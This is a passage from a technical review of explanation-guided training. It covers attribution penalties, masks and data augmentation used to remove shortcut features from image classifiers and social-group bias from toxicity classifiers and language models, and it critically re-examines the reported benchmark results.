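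Ross and colleagues first tried their gradient penalty on tiny coloured images that could be labelled equally well by either of two rules: whether the four corner pixels shared a colour, or whether the three pixels in the top middle all differed. Without the penalty, their networks learned the corner rule every time. Penalising the corner gradients made the networks learn the other rule instead. This took about 1,000 annotated images, or 5% of the data, but 50 were enough if every training batch included some of them.

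They report that the penalty also overcomes the grey square in DecoyMNIST. In a later rerun by Ghitu and colleagues, the penalty raised average accuracy from 63.9% to 92.2% and worst-group accuracy from 22.4% to 85.4%.

*Interpretations Are Useful* (Rieger et al., 2020) replaced the gradient with contextual decomposition, which splits each layer's activations into a part that comes from a chosen set of features and a part that comes from everything else. The chosen set can be a whole bandage, so the penalty can act on the joint effect of its pixels and on their interactions. The paper's division of the skin-lesion images became a standard benchmark.

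By 2023 researchers had proposed many combinations of loss and attribution method, mostly on simple datasets and with different evaluations. Rao, Böhle and colleagues, in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, compared them on ordinary photographs, using bounding boxes around the objects instead of exact outlines. One of their four losses was a version of the penalty by Ross and colleagues that works with any attribution. Two others push the model to highlight the whole box. Their own, the Energy loss, maximises the share of positive attribution that falls inside the box:

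$$\frac{\sum_p M_p A_p^{+}}{\sum_p A_p^{+}}$$

Here $A_p^{+}$ is the positive attribution of pixel $p$, and $M_p$ is 1 inside the box, so this mask marks the pixels the model should use.

On the PASCAL VOC photographs, the Energy loss gave the best trade-off between the share of positive attribution inside the boxes and the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy. It worked best with B-cos networks, whose architecture makes each pixel's contribution easy to read off. One such network reached a share of 71.7% at an F1 score of 79.4%, while the best ordinary ResNet-50 reached 55.8% at 69.0%. With boxes on only 25 images, 1% of the training set, the share rose by up to 23 points and F1 fell by 0.3.

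These gains show that training can change attributions, which is unsurprising when the loss and the measure are the same formula. Some guided models also classified better, by up to 1.4 points of F1, but accuracy and localisation mostly traded off. Rao and colleagues note that the test photographs contain the same context as the training ones, so a model that ignores the context loses useful evidence.

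Their experiment on Waterbirds-100 is more informative because the background stops predicting the bird at test time. With boxes on a random 1% of the training images, the Energy loss raised accuracy on waterbirds on land from 43.4% to 56.1%, averaged over four runs, which is still only slightly better than guessing between two answers. A loss that rewards uniform attribution across the box reached 51.1%. They also reversed the task, so that the model had to identify land or water and the bird was the distraction. Here the Energy loss raised worst-group accuracy from 56.6% to 62.8%. The same boxes worked for both tasks because they only mark where the bird is, and the developer decides whether to treat it as the shortcut.

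### R4 on six datasets

Ghitu and colleagues tested R4, the penalty on the steepest masked gradient near each example, on six datasets. Three of these, DecoyMNIST, DecoyDERM and DecoyIMDB, have planted shortcuts. DecoyDERM puts coloured patches in the corners of skin images. DecoyIMDB is a set of film reviews in which every positive training review begins with the word "spielberg" and every negative one with "jonah". In the test reviews, one of the two words appears at random.

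The other three are the skin-lesion images, microscope images of plant leaves in which the background reveals the class, and Salient ImageNet, which contains photographs with masks marking known spurious regions.

The comparison methods were the gradient penalty, a smoothed version that averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and the interval bounds of Heo and colleagues, with and without the gradient penalty. Each cell below gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in per cent. A dash means no reported result.

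| Method | DecoyMNIST | DecoyDERM | DecoyIMDB | Skin lesions | Plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.9 / 22.4 | 50.3 / 48.4 | 50.0 / 0.1 | 82.0 / 51.7 | 70.8 / 52.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 92.2 / 85.4 | 68.4 / 68.3 | 71.4 / 64.7 | 72.5 / 63.0 | 74.5 / 64.8 |
| Smoothed gradient penalty | 93.3 / 85.3 | 71.0 / 70.8 | 74.0 / 68.6 | 86.2 / 64.6 | 69.8 / 61.9 |
| Interval bounds | 89.7 / 83.7 | 68.9 / 67.5 | – | 82.8 / 69.6 | 75.8 / 72.4 |
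| Interval bounds and gradient penalty | 93.1 / 88.1 | 70.2 / 70.1 | – | 83.3 / 70.9 | 76.5 / 76.0 |
| Rand-R4 | 93.3 / 88.9 | 71.1 / 69.5 | 78.2 / 74.0 | 87.3 / 78.2 | 67.2 / 66.5 |
| Adv-R4 | 93.5 / 89.5 | 72.3 / 70.5 | 86.8 / 83.0 | 85.7 / 66.7 | 79.6 / 79.2 |
| Cert-R4 | 97.0 / 94.7 | 78.2 / 78.1 | – | 85.4 / 71.5 | 82.7 / 82.3 |

With ordinary training, the film-review model classified 0.1% of the examples in its worst group correctly, because it had learned to rely almost entirely on one planted word.

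On Salient ImageNet, ordinary training and Adv-R4 both reached 99.1% accuracy. But a score that compares the model's sensitivity to relevant regions with its sensitivity to spurious ones was 48.5 with ordinary training and 68.5 with Adv-R4.

Ghitu and colleagues claim that R4 consistently cuts misclassifications by 20% compared with the best earlier methods. On each dataset, the best R4 variant has a lower average error than the best competing method, by 8% on skin lesions, 25% on DecoyDERM, 27% on plants, 49% on DecoyIMDB and 55% on DecoyMNIST. Worst-group error is lower by about 25% or more on all five, so the claim fails only for average error on skin lesions.

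However, no variant is best on every dataset, and a developer has to choose one before seeing the test results. On skin lesions, Cert-R4 makes only 2% fewer worst-group errors than the best rival, and Adv-R4 makes more than that rival. Some results also vary a lot between runs. On DecoyIMDB, the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy is 12 points for Adv-R4 and 25 for the smoothed gradient penalty.

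On skin lesions, the plain gradient penalty reduced average accuracy from 82.0% to 72.5%. Ghitu and colleagues also bounded how much the gradients can vary when the masked pixels change. The bound fell from 0.42 to 0.002 in the masked regions, as intended, but it also fell from 0.45 to 0.002 in the rest of the image, because the network had become insensitive to the lesion as well as the bandage.

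### Masks or weight decay?

Ghitu and colleagues also claim that R4 needs masks on only 20% of the training examples. On DecoyMNIST, the worst-group accuracy of Cert-R4 stayed about the same as they removed masks and collapsed only when none were left, while accuracy with the gradient penalty and the interval bounds fell quickly. But the experiment also reduced weight decay in proportion to the share of masks, so Cert-R4's large advantage may not be due to the missing masks alone.

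In an earlier version of the experiment, which held weight decay fixed, every method that used weight decay scored about the same regardless of how many masks it had. Ghitu and colleagues suggest that in many earlier methods, weight decay may reduce reliance on the shortcut more than the masks do, or may at least be necessary. On DecoyMNIST, raising or lowering weight decay from its tuned value reduced accuracy for most methods. On DecoyDERM, the share of masks mattered somewhat more.

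This also complicates the main comparison, because the ordinary training in the table uses no regularisation. The rise in worst-group accuracy from 22.4% to 85.4% on DecoyMNIST therefore reflects both the gradient penalty and weight decay. A fairer baseline would use the same weight decay with no masks, or with random ones. Cert-R4 gives the best evidence that the masks matter, since it used no weight decay on DecoyMNIST and still failed without masks. It is also the most fragile variant, and its accuracy dropped rapidly when the network had more or fewer layers than the one its settings were tuned for.

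### Which annotation errors do harm

Ghitu and colleagues damaged the masks by moving them far from the shortcut, shifting them slightly, shrinking them or enlarging them. Enlarging the masks lowered accuracy the most, while shrinking them hardly affected it. Both large and small shifts also lowered accuracy, particularly on DecoyDERM, where the masks are large. Ghitu and colleagues conclude that practitioners should care more about mask quality than quantity.

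Rao and colleagues found that enlarging their bounding boxes by up to 50% barely affected models trained with the Energy loss. This doesn't contradict the R4 result, because their boxes mark the object, whereas R4's masks mark what the model should ignore. An oversized box therefore leaves some background unpenalised, as a shrunken R4 mask does. In both experiments, missing some of the shortcut did less harm than penalising part of the object, which is what an oversized R4 mask does. With the loss that favours uniform attribution, however, larger boxes made the results markedly worse, because that loss trains the model to highlight the extra background.

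The small effect of shrinking on DecoyMNIST is a little surprising, because in principle the network could have identified the digit from the shade of a single uncovered pixel of the grey square.

Hong, Chen and colleagues, in *From Attribution to Action*, give a theoretical reason to avoid masks that cover too much. Ruling out a feature raises the lowest achievable error if that feature carries information about the label that the remaining features don't provide. They also tested guidance from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose program that outlines objects without information about the task. They trained classifiers on eight sets of photographs with no explanation guidance, with SAM outlines as the target for the attributions, or with the brightness of each pixel as the target.

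| Photographs | No guidance | SAM outlines | Pixel brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC2007 | 85.6 | 85.5 | 86.9 |
| LabelMe | 80.3 | 77.7 | 78.8 |
| Caltech101 | 99.95 | 99.80 | 99.86 |
| SUN09 | 81.8 | 79.7 | 80.1 |
| Location 38 | 77.4 | 80.0 | 78.0 |
| Location 43 | 74.9 | 72.0 | 70.1 |
| Location 46 | 74.0 | 73.1 | 75.9 |
| Location 100 | 88.4 | 89.1 | 89.5 |

SAM outlines lowered accuracy on six of the eight sets. Hong and colleagues write that both kinds of external mask improve performance over no guidance. These figures contradict that claim, but they support the broader argument that poor guidance can hurt. Pixel brightness doesn't indicate which part of a photograph matters, yet it gave higher accuracy than the SAM outlines on six sets. Many of the differences are small and reported without error bars. Still, a gain over unguided training is weak evidence that a model has learned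 from the content of its masks.

### Guidance without human masks

To replace SAM, Hong and colleagues propose ALIGN, which trains a small second network, the masker, alongside the classifier. The masker produces a mask $M$ of relevant pixels by minimising

$$\bigl(f_y(x \odot M) - f_y(x \odot (1-M)) - 1\bigr)^2$$

where $f_y$ is the classifier's probability for the correct label. The loss is small when the classifier is confident given only the masked-in pixels and unsure given only the rest. Two further terms favour small, smooth masks. The classifier then trains on the labels and on agreement between its Grad-CAM attributions, which come from a late layer of the network, and the current mask. The two networks take turns.

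ALIGN was more accurate than unguided training on six of the eight sets, by 0.03 to 6.3 points. Hong and colleagues also trained on one photograph collection and tested on another, in twelve combinations. ALIGN was more accurate than all four other methods in eight of them and less accurate than unguided training in the other four. The worst case was training on SUN09 and testing on Caltech101, where ALIGN scored 65.8% and unguided training scored 73.4%.

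None of these datasets has a planted shortcut, and I expect ALIGN would struggle with one. Suppose the classifier has learned to rely on the grey square in DecoyMNIST. A mask that selects only the square would then give the masker a nearly perfect score, and its small size would also be desirable. The next step would train the classifier to rely on the square even more. ALIGN avoids the need for annotations, but they were the only source of information about which features are legitimate.

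A vision-language model, trained on images and text, can supply that information from a short description. *Vision-Language Guided Evidence Alignment for Robust Classification* (Yang, 2026), an undergraduate honours thesis, uses such a model to locate a "bird" and separate it from a list of background terms. After some ordinary training, the classifier's own map of evidence has to match the vision-language model's map. On Waterbirds-100 this raised worst-group accuracy from 40.3% to 84.8%, and on DecoyMNIST from 0.0% to 95.8%.

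The timing of the guidance mattered a lot. On Waterbirds-100, worst-group accuracy was only 63.4% when Yang trained on labels and maps together from the start, and 44.6% when Yang trained on the maps first. Better maps alone did not help an older language-guided method that penalises input gradients, which reached 57.2% with its own maps and 40.9% with Yang's. Yang's training procedure reached 76.2% with one set of the older maps. Errors in a minority of maps did little damage. Worst-group accuracy was 84.0% after Yang inverted 15% of the maps so that they highlighted the background.

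These numbers are not directly comparable with the 56.1% that Rao and colleagues obtained using boxes on 1% of the images. Yang used a map for every training image. Yang also tuned each method on validation images in which the background no longer predicted the bird, while Rao and colleagues used validation images in which it still did.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, use attribution to alter training images instead of penalising the model. Their method, SS-CA, divides an image into regions and searches greedily for those whose removal would push the prediction towards a rival class, such as from goose to coot. It fills these regions with a mixture of blurred and averaged content and trains on the altered image with the original label, so the model has to recognise the goose from the remaining evidence. No gradient flows through the attribution. No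 one has to identify which features are wrong either, because the method is designed so that the model learns to do without any dominant cue.

Chen and colleagues tested SS-CA on ImageNet photographs and on drawings and other renditions of the same objects. With a CLIP image encoder, accuracy rose from 71.4% to 77.1% on photographs and from 31.6% to 49.7% on renditions. With a ResNet-101, accuracy fell from 79.0% to 78.9% on photographs and rose from 36.8% to 38.4% on renditions.

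The 18-point gain with CLIP is remarkable because the encoder was frozen and only a linear classifier on top of it changed. Before Chen and colleagues added their filling strategy, the same attribution method reached 34.8% on renditions, so the filling accounts for about 15 of the 18 points and the choice of regions explains little of the gain. Filling randomly chosen regions in the same way would show how much the attribution contributes.

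Their ablation also suggests that poor guidance can reduce accuracy. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, choosing regions with a counterfactual form of Grad-CAM lowered accuracy from 89.5% to 89.1%, while using their own attribution method raised it to 91.1%.

SS-CA may also be least effective when a model relies most on a shortcut, because it keeps an altered image only if the model still classifies it correctly. A model that relied entirely on the grey square would often fail once the square was blurred, so the method would discard the images that could correct the model.

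### Someone has to know the shortcut

Because the shortcut is known, these experiments have a ground truth that attribution research usually lacks. The improvements on DecoyMNIST and Waterbirds are therefore real changes in what the models can do, even where weight decay or tuning may have caused part of the improvement.

Experimenters start with knowledge of the shortcut that a developer may not have. Every mask in DecoyMNIST covers the right square because the program that drew the square can also draw the mask. The vision-language approach needs the same knowledge in words. For DecoyMNIST, Yang supplied background terms that included "corner" and "patch".

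A developer who already knows the shortcut often has simpler options. Repainting each grey square in a random shade would stop the shade from predicting the digit, without requiring a penalty or second derivatives. Ross and colleagues prefer a soft penalty to deleting features because annotations can be imprecise. That is a fair argument when bandages overlap a lesion, but a weak one when the squares are in a corner.

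Attribution guidance is also less necessary when the training data contain counterexamples. On Waterbirds-95, where 5% of training images break the pattern, a method that retrains only the last layer, with extra weight on poorly predicted examples, reached 90.4% in the worst group without using masks. Yang's guided model reached 87.1%. On Waterbirds-100, which has no such images, the retraining method fell to 38.4%. Masks are most valuable when the data contain no exceptions to the shortcut, which is also when the developer is least likely to notice the shortcut.

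Ross and colleagues suggested a way to search for unknown shortcuts. They train a model, mask the features with its largest gradients, train a second model that avoids them, and repeat until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing. An expert then chooses among the models, and so still has to recognise which rule is the shortcut but no longer has to guess it in advance. On the tiny coloured images, which had exactly two rules in separate places, the first model used the corners, the second used the top row, and the third performed no better than chance.

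## Studies of social bias in language models

In toxicity detection, the suspect features are the words that name social groups, so developers can list them in advance. These words are harder to handle than a grey square in the corner of an image, because whether a comment is hateful often depends on whom it is about. A classifier that ignored group names altogether would miss some abuse.

### The first penalties on identity words

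Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, trained a small convolutional network on 95,692 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. It gave "I am gay" a 0.915 probability of being toxic and "I am straight" a probability of 0.085. They then trained the network with a penalty on integrated gradients:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{i \in I} (a_i - k)^2$$

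Here $I$ is the set of identity words in the comment, and $k$ is their target attribution, which Liu and Avci set to zero. After this training, the two sentences scored 0.141 and 0.144.

They compared the penalty with giving extra weight to comments that contain identity words, and with replacing every identity word with the same placeholder. They tested on real comments and on templates such as "Being [identity] is wonderful" and "I hate [identity]". For the templates, they measured how far each identity word's false positive rate was from the overall rate and added up the differences, then did the same for false negatives.

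| Training | F1, all comments | F1, comments with identity words | False positive differences, templates | False negative differences, templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.728 | 0.692 | 2.77 | 3.51 |
| Extra weight | 0.739 | 0.704 | 2.90 | 3.06 |
| Placeholder | 0.607 | 0.528 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Attribution penalty | 0.752 | 0.697 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Replacing group names with a placeholder gets a perfect score of zero on the templates because the network receives the same sentence whichever group the template names. However, it also makes the network perform much worse on real comments, which the penalty does not.

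However, the penalty had a much smaller effect on real comments than on templates. Among real comments with identity words, it reduced false positives from 1.1% to 0.8% of comments, while false negatives rose from 5.7% to 5.8%. The templates contain few other words, and the group named never affects the correct label, so a classifier can do well on them by ignoring identity words. Liu and Avci acknowledge that their classifier also ignores these words when someone uses them as insults.

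The penalty was expensive. Training took 30 minutes instead of one with 50 gradients per integral, and six minutes with 10.

Liu and Avci also tried the opposite, setting $k=1$ for a list of toxic words to increase their attributions. This made the classifier much more accurate when it was trained on only 1% or 5% of the data, but the advantage shrank with more data. With the smallest training sets, a rule that flagged any comment containing a listed word did even better.

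### Using group names in context

Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, wanted a classifier that still used group names but relied more on the words around them. They fine-tuned BERT, a small pretrained language model, on posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech. To find words to penalise, they trained a linear classifier on the same posts and picked 25 group names from its most heavily weighted words.

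Their attribution method, Sampling and Occlusion (SOC), scores a word $p$ as

$$\phi(p) = \mathbb{E}_{x_\delta}\bigl[s(x) - s(x \setminus p)\bigr]$$

where $s$ is the classifier's score for "hate" minus its score for "not hate", and $x \setminus p$ is the text with the word masked. The average runs over different neighbouring words $x_\delta$, which a language model supplies. The penalty $\alpha\,\phi(p)^2$ therefore limits a group name's average effect across contexts. The name can still raise the score beside a dehumanising phrase if it lowers the score elsewhere. Penalising ordinary occlusion limits the effect in the actual sentence and leaves less room for this.

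To measure false positives, Kennedy and colleagues ran the classifiers on 12,500 New York Times articles that contain the 25 terms. They assumed none of the articles is hateful, so accuracy is the share of articles a classifier does not flag. The table gives averages over ten runs, in per cent.

| Training | Precision, Gab | Recall, Gab | F1, Gab | Accuracy, news articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.9 | 66.8 | 67.9 | 77.8 |
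| Group terms removed | 67.6 | 60.1 | 63.4 | 89.8 |
| Occlusion penalty, $\alpha=0.1$ | 60.6 | 69.7 | 64.1 | 89.4 |
| SOC penalty, $\alpha=0.1$ | 70.2 | 69.0 | 69.5 | 83.2 |
| SOC penalty, $\alpha=1$ | 64.3 | 69.4 | 66.7 | 90.1 |

The stronger SOC penalty cut false positives on the news articles from 22% to 10%. Deleting the group terms cut them nearly as much. The best argument for the penalty over deletion is that the penalised classifier found 69% of the hateful posts, compared with only 60% with deletion.

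Kennedy and colleagues say that their method reduces false positives while maintaining or improving performance on hate speech, but no single setting did best on both. The weaker penalty had the highest F1 but removed only about a quarter of the false positives, while the stronger one had a slightly lower F1 than ordinary training. The F1 differences between ordinary training and the SOC penalties are also smaller than the standard deviation across ordinary training runs, which was 3.1 points.

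Classifiers trained on Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, had less room to improve. The stronger penalty raised their accuracy on news articles from 92.3% to 95.4% and lowered F1 from 55.4 to 55.0. It also lowered F1 from 42.8 to 39.2 for classifiers trained on Gab and tested on Stormfront, but raised it from 53.8 to 56.8 for those trained on Stormfront and tested on Gab.

Kennedy and colleagues also ranked words by their average SOC score before and after training. "Muslim" fell by 1,855 places, which the penalty directly trains for. "Infection" rose by 2,556, and they interpret such changes as a sign that the classifier had learned to recognise dehumanising language. But "stayed" rose by 5,606 places and "alive" by 1,013 to enter the top 20, so some of the reordering looks like noise.

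Training was much faster than with integrated gradients. An epoch took 2.5 times as long as usual with the occlusion penalty and 3.9 times as long with SOC.

### Four measures of bias

The news articles contain the same words that the penalty covered, and accuracy on them does not show whether errors fall equally on different groups. Wang and colleagues measured this directly in a much broader study. They used comments from two collections with toxicity labels, Civil Comments and Jigsaw, that mention a group defined by race (Black or white), gender (female or male) or religion (Christian, Muslim or Jewish). They excluded slurs, which are reasonable evidence of toxicity.

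Wang and colleagues trained only BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model. They also studied three larger generative models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, but only by asking them whether each comment was toxic. Their results on training therefore do not cover generative models.

Three of their four fairness measures are group disparities, calculated as

$$\text{Disp}_M = \sum_{g \in G} \bigl|M_g - \overline{M}\bigr|$$

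where $M_g$ is the accuracy, false positive rate or false negative rate for group $g$, and $\overline{M}$ is the average over all groups. With two groups, this is simply the gap between them. If a classifier misses 30% of the toxic comments about one group and 20% of those about the other, the disparity is $5+5=10$ percentage points. The religion scores add up three differences, so they are not comparable with the scores for race and gender.

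The fourth measure averages individual unfairness over the $N$ test comments:

$$\text{Avg}_{IU} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} IU(x_n)$$

As before, $IU(x)$ is the change in the predicted label's probability after a counterfactual swap of the group. The values below are in percentage points.

Wang and colleagues tested 16 variants of attribution. Eight come from the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and DeepLift, which compares a network's activations with those for a baseline input. Each of these four methods scores every dimension of a token's embedding, and the variants combine the scores by taking either the mean or the L2 norm, which measures their overall size and ignores their signs. Three more variants use attention weights, either directly or combined across layers. Another two use occlusion, one with the sign of the score and one without.

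The last three are KernelSHAP, which approximates Shapley values; DecompX, which tracks each token's contribution through the layers; and Progressive Inference, which uses a generative model's intermediate predictions. DecompX was used only on the two smaller models, and Progressive Inference only on the generative ones.

### Finding biased predictions

An attribution is useful for detecting bias if it gives group names high scores on the comments where swapping the group would change the prediction most. For each comment, Wang and colleagues took the score with the largest absolute value among the words that name the group. They correlated these scores with individual unfairness separately for each group and predicted label, then averaged the absolute correlations.

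Results for race on Civil Comments differ widely between methods. Comprehensiveness, which measures faithfulness by removing the highest-scoring words, is reported for BERT.

| Attribution | Correlation, BERT | Comprehensiveness, BERT | Correlation, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion without sign | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.26 |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 13.16 | 0.27 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 4.50 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients, L2 | 0.57 | 4.81 | 0.25 |
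| Gradient, L2 | 0.50 | 4.82 | 0.32 |
| DecompX | 0.40 | 16.08 | – |
| Gradient times input, mean | 0.30 | 7.44 | 0.17 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.21 | 5.99 | 0.02 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.77 | 0.06 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the best attributions detect biased predictions effectively. This holds for BERT, but for Qwen3-4B the best correlation is only 0.32, which means that the attribution accounts for about a tenth of the variation in individual unfairness. Averaging absolute correlations also slightly overstates how well all the methods perform, because it counts a negative correlation as a success.

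The faithfulness scores did not predict which attributions would detect bias well. DecompX had the highest comprehensiveness but only a moderate correlation, while occlusion without its sign had low comprehensiveness but a high correlation. This makes sense because comprehensiveness depends on all the words and on whether each one supports the prediction, whereas detecting bias depends only on how large the effect of one or a few words is.

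Attributions identified unfair answers better than asking the model about its own bias did. Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3 whether stereotypes had influenced each of 4,000 answers, and it answered yes for 86. Those 86 had lower average individual unfairness than the rest (0.07 compared with 2.59). The half of the answers with the highest gradient scores had an average of 5.02, compared with 0.09 for the other half.

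They also showed attributions for 48 comments to human annotators, who rated how much each prediction relied on racial bias. When the annotators saw occlusion attributions without their sign, their ratings had a correlation of 0.43 with individual unfairness. They found gradient times input with the L2 norm easiest to interpret, but ratings based on it had a correlation of only 0.12.

A developer who has a list of group names can also swap them in the input and run the model again. With two groups, this takes one extra run and measures individual unfairness directly. Attributions are more helpful when a swap would produce nonsense, or when the developer is looking for suspect words that are not on the list.

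### Choosing the fairest model

Wang and colleagues next asked whether attributions could identify the fairest of several models. They ranked models by the average absolute attribution on group names in a validation set, then compared this ranking with individual unfairness on the test set. As a baseline, they ranked the models by individual unfairness on the validation set.

No attribution consistently matched the baseline. For the generative models, the baseline ranked every model correctly, while the attributions were worse than a random ranking at finding the fairest one. Wang and colleagues advise against using attributions for this purpose, especially since they often take more computation than measuring unfairness directly.

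Their explanation is that debiasing changes how a model distributes attributions, so two models' scores may not be comparable even if each model's scores are informative about its own predictions.

Group disparities were even harder to predict. Neither attributions nor validation-set disparities predicted better than chance how the models would rank by disparity on the test set. This suggests that many of the differences in disparity between these models are noise, so an apparent reduction after training could be noise too.

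### Penalising the attributions in training

For training, Wang and colleagues used the loss

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{debias}}, \qquad L_{\text{debias}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \lVert a_{g_j} \rVert$$

where $a_{g_j}$ is the attribution of the $j$-th of $m$ words that name the group. For methods that score each embedding dimension, they tried both the L1 norm, which adds up absolute values, and the L2 norm. The occlusion version was simpler: it penalised the change in probability after masking all the group names at once.

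They report that penalties substantially reduced the false negative disparity for race, gender and religion. Penalties also reduced individual unfairness for race, the accuracy disparity for gender and all three group disparities for religion. The pattern was similar for BERT and RoBERTa and on both datasets. Attention penalties worked well on BERT. Occlusion reduced bias most on RoBERTa, but it often reduced accuracy more as well. Gradient times input with the L2 norm and the attention penalties gave the best overall balance.

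Attention penalties can work even if attention is not a faithful attribution, because lowering attention to a group name directly reduces how much information that word contributes to other positions.

Appendix G of the study gives exact figures for integrated gradients applied to race bias in BERT on Civil Comments. Lower values mean less bias.

| Measure | Ordinary training | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
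|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy disparity | 1.63 | 3.34 | 3.42 |
| False positive disparity | 1.04 | 3.34 | 3.67 |
| False negative disparity | 8.85 | 2.14 | 3.42 |
| Average individual unfairness | 3.64 | 2.98 | 2.90 |

The main success is the large fall in false negative disparity, and accuracy dropped by only 0.4 to 1.3 points. But the accuracy disparity doubled and the false positive disparity more than tripled. Two values, 3.34 under L1 and 3.42 under L2, are each repeated across different measures. This looks odd for averages over three runs and may be a copying error.

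The penalty reduced individual unfairness by 0.66 to 0.74 points, which is modest given that the study's two scores for an ordinary BERT classifier differ by 0.47 points (3.17 in the main comparison and 3.64 in the appendix). On false negative disparity, the ordinary classifier scored 10.04 in the main comparison and 8.85 in the appendix, and the penalty reduced the disparity by much more than that difference.

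Researchers originally penalised identity words to reduce false positives, which silence people who mention their own group. In Wang and colleagues' main comparison, however, the false positive disparity of ordinary BERT was only 0.50 for race and 0.03 for gender, so there was little disparity to reduce.

They also tested an incomplete list of group names. For gender, they penalised only five pronouns but measured fairness with a list of 222 words per gender. Bias fell only slightly less than with the full list. This is encouraging, although pronouns are so common that five may cover a large share of the comments.

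### How the choice of model affects the result

These results depend partly on how Wang and colleagues chose the penalty strength. They tried $\alpha$ values of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100, and kept the model with the highest validation score

$$H = \frac{2\,A\,(100-U)}{A + (100-U)}$$

where $A$ is accuracy and $U$ is one of the four bias measures. This harmonic mean rewards a model for being both accurate and fair.

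The same study reports that Dimanov and colleagues (2020) found that reducing the influence of sensitive features could harm both accuracy and fairness. Wang and colleagues attribute their different result to selecting models based on fairness, whereas the earlier work tuned for accuracy alone. This is plausible, because selecting for accuracy can favour a penalty too weak to change much. Confirming it would require selecting from the same trained models by accuracy alone and comparing the results.

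Wang and colleagues selected a model separately for each bias measure, so the four improvements can come from four different models, whereas a developer has to deploy one. In the results for integrated gradients, for example, the L1 model with a false negative disparity of 2.14 had an accuracy of 77.98%, while the model selected for individual unfairness had an accuracy of 78.37%. The table does not give the first model's individual unfairness or the second model's false negative disparity.

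Integrated gradients improved two of the measures, but the harmonic mean rose for only one of them. For false negative disparity, it rose from 84.6 to 86.8 with the L1 penalty. For individual unfairness, it fell slightly, from 86.8 to 86.7 with L1 and 86.6 with L2, because the loss of accuracy outweighed the gain in fairness.

### Swapping groups in the training data

Counterfactual data augmentation needs no attributions. The developer copies training comments, replaces the social group named in each copy and keeps the label. If "My neighbour is Muslim and teaches chemistry" is labelled harmless, the classifier also learns that the same sentence with "Christian" or "Jewish" is harmless. Individual unfairness measures how much the same kind of swap changes the classifier's output, so this method trains almost directly for a good score on that metric.

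Wang and colleagues found that augmentation reduced individual unfairness for every bias type, dataset and trained model. The other measures were less consistent, as the results for BERT on Civil Comments show. Each cell gives the value after ordinary training, then after augmentation.

| Measure | Race | Gender | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78.38 → 76.83 | 88.05 → 86.70 | 85.93 → 84.83 |
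| Accuracy disparity | 2.05 → 2.35 | 3.30 → 3.60 | 18.07 → 14.13 |
| False positive disparity | 0.50 → 5.88 | 0.03 → 2.00 | 5.77 → 5.67 |
| False negative disparity | 10.04 → 18.45 | 11.98 → 7.57 | 30.90 → 24.12 |
| Average individual unfairness | 3.17 → 0.50 | 0.66 → 0.50 | 1.27 → 0.90 |

For race, the classifier became far less sensitive to the group name, but the share of toxic comments it missed varied much more between groups. Both can happen even without proxies for the group. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of openly abusive comments and 40% of comments that only insinuate. If 80% of the toxic comments about group A are openly abusive, but only 40% of those about group B are, it catches 80% of the toxic comments about A and 60% of those about B. The false negative disparity is 20 points, even if swapping A and B never changes a prediction. An ordinary classifier might partly compensate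 by flagging comments about B more readily, but augmentation would prevent this.

An attribution penalty on the group name could have the same effect. For race, the best reason to prefer a penalty to augmentation is that the penalties reduced the false negative disparity, while augmentation increased it. Augmentation reduced individual unfairness more.

In Appendix K, Wang and colleagues combine augmentation with a penalty on gradient times input. They report the combined scores and how much these differ from the scores for each method alone. The single-method scores below are calculated from those figures.

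| Training | Individual unfairness, race | Individual unfairness, gender |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| L1 penalty | 1.47 | 0.55 |
| L2 penalty | 2.76 | 0.64 |
| Augmentation and L1 penalty | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Augmentation and L2 penalty | 0.21 | 0.37 |

Both combinations beat either method alone, and the L1 version almost eliminated individual unfairness. The penalty also improved results when combined with data balanced by group, or by group and label.

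But a classifier that gave every comment the same probability would also have zero individual unfairness. Appendix K reports neither accuracy nor group disparities for the combined methods, so their nearly perfect scores could come from a fair classifier or a useless one. The L2 results are less extreme and perhaps more credible, but they also need to be checked against accuracy and group disparities.

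### Adjusting neurons in a generative model

Attributions can also guide changes to a generative model without training. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, use component attributions to choose neurons, then hold those neurons' activations constant. The neurons supply the input to the model's last layer, which calculates the scores for possible next words.

Lin and colleagues begin by finding words that trigger stereotypes. They use GPT-4 to generate candidate words, insert these into templates such as "The gender of this sensitive person is", and measure the entropy of the tested model's probabilities for the possible groups. Low entropy means that the model strongly favours one group, so they keep the words that produce the lowest values. For Llama-3.1, the top adjectives for gender included "gentle" and "nurturing".

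Their forward method scores neuron $j$, with original activation $\bar h_j$, by an integrated gradient of $1/H$:

$$\bar h_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial\, \bigl[H\bigl(p(d \mid \alpha \bar h_j)\bigr)\bigr]^{-1}}{\partial h_j}\, d\alpha$$

Here $p(d \mid \alpha \bar h_j)$ is the probability of group $d$ when the neuron has a fraction $\alpha$ of its usual activation. A high score means the neuron helps make the model confident about the group. The backward method instead uses prompts that name a group, and scores each neuron by how much it makes the model's choice of stereotyped words differ between groups. Both methods fix the highest-scoring neurons at a constant value.

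StereoSet measures how often a model prefers a stereotyped completion to one that contradicts the stereotype. The ideal is 50%.

| Model and topic | Unmodified | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, gender | 77.3 | 68.8 | 69.8 |
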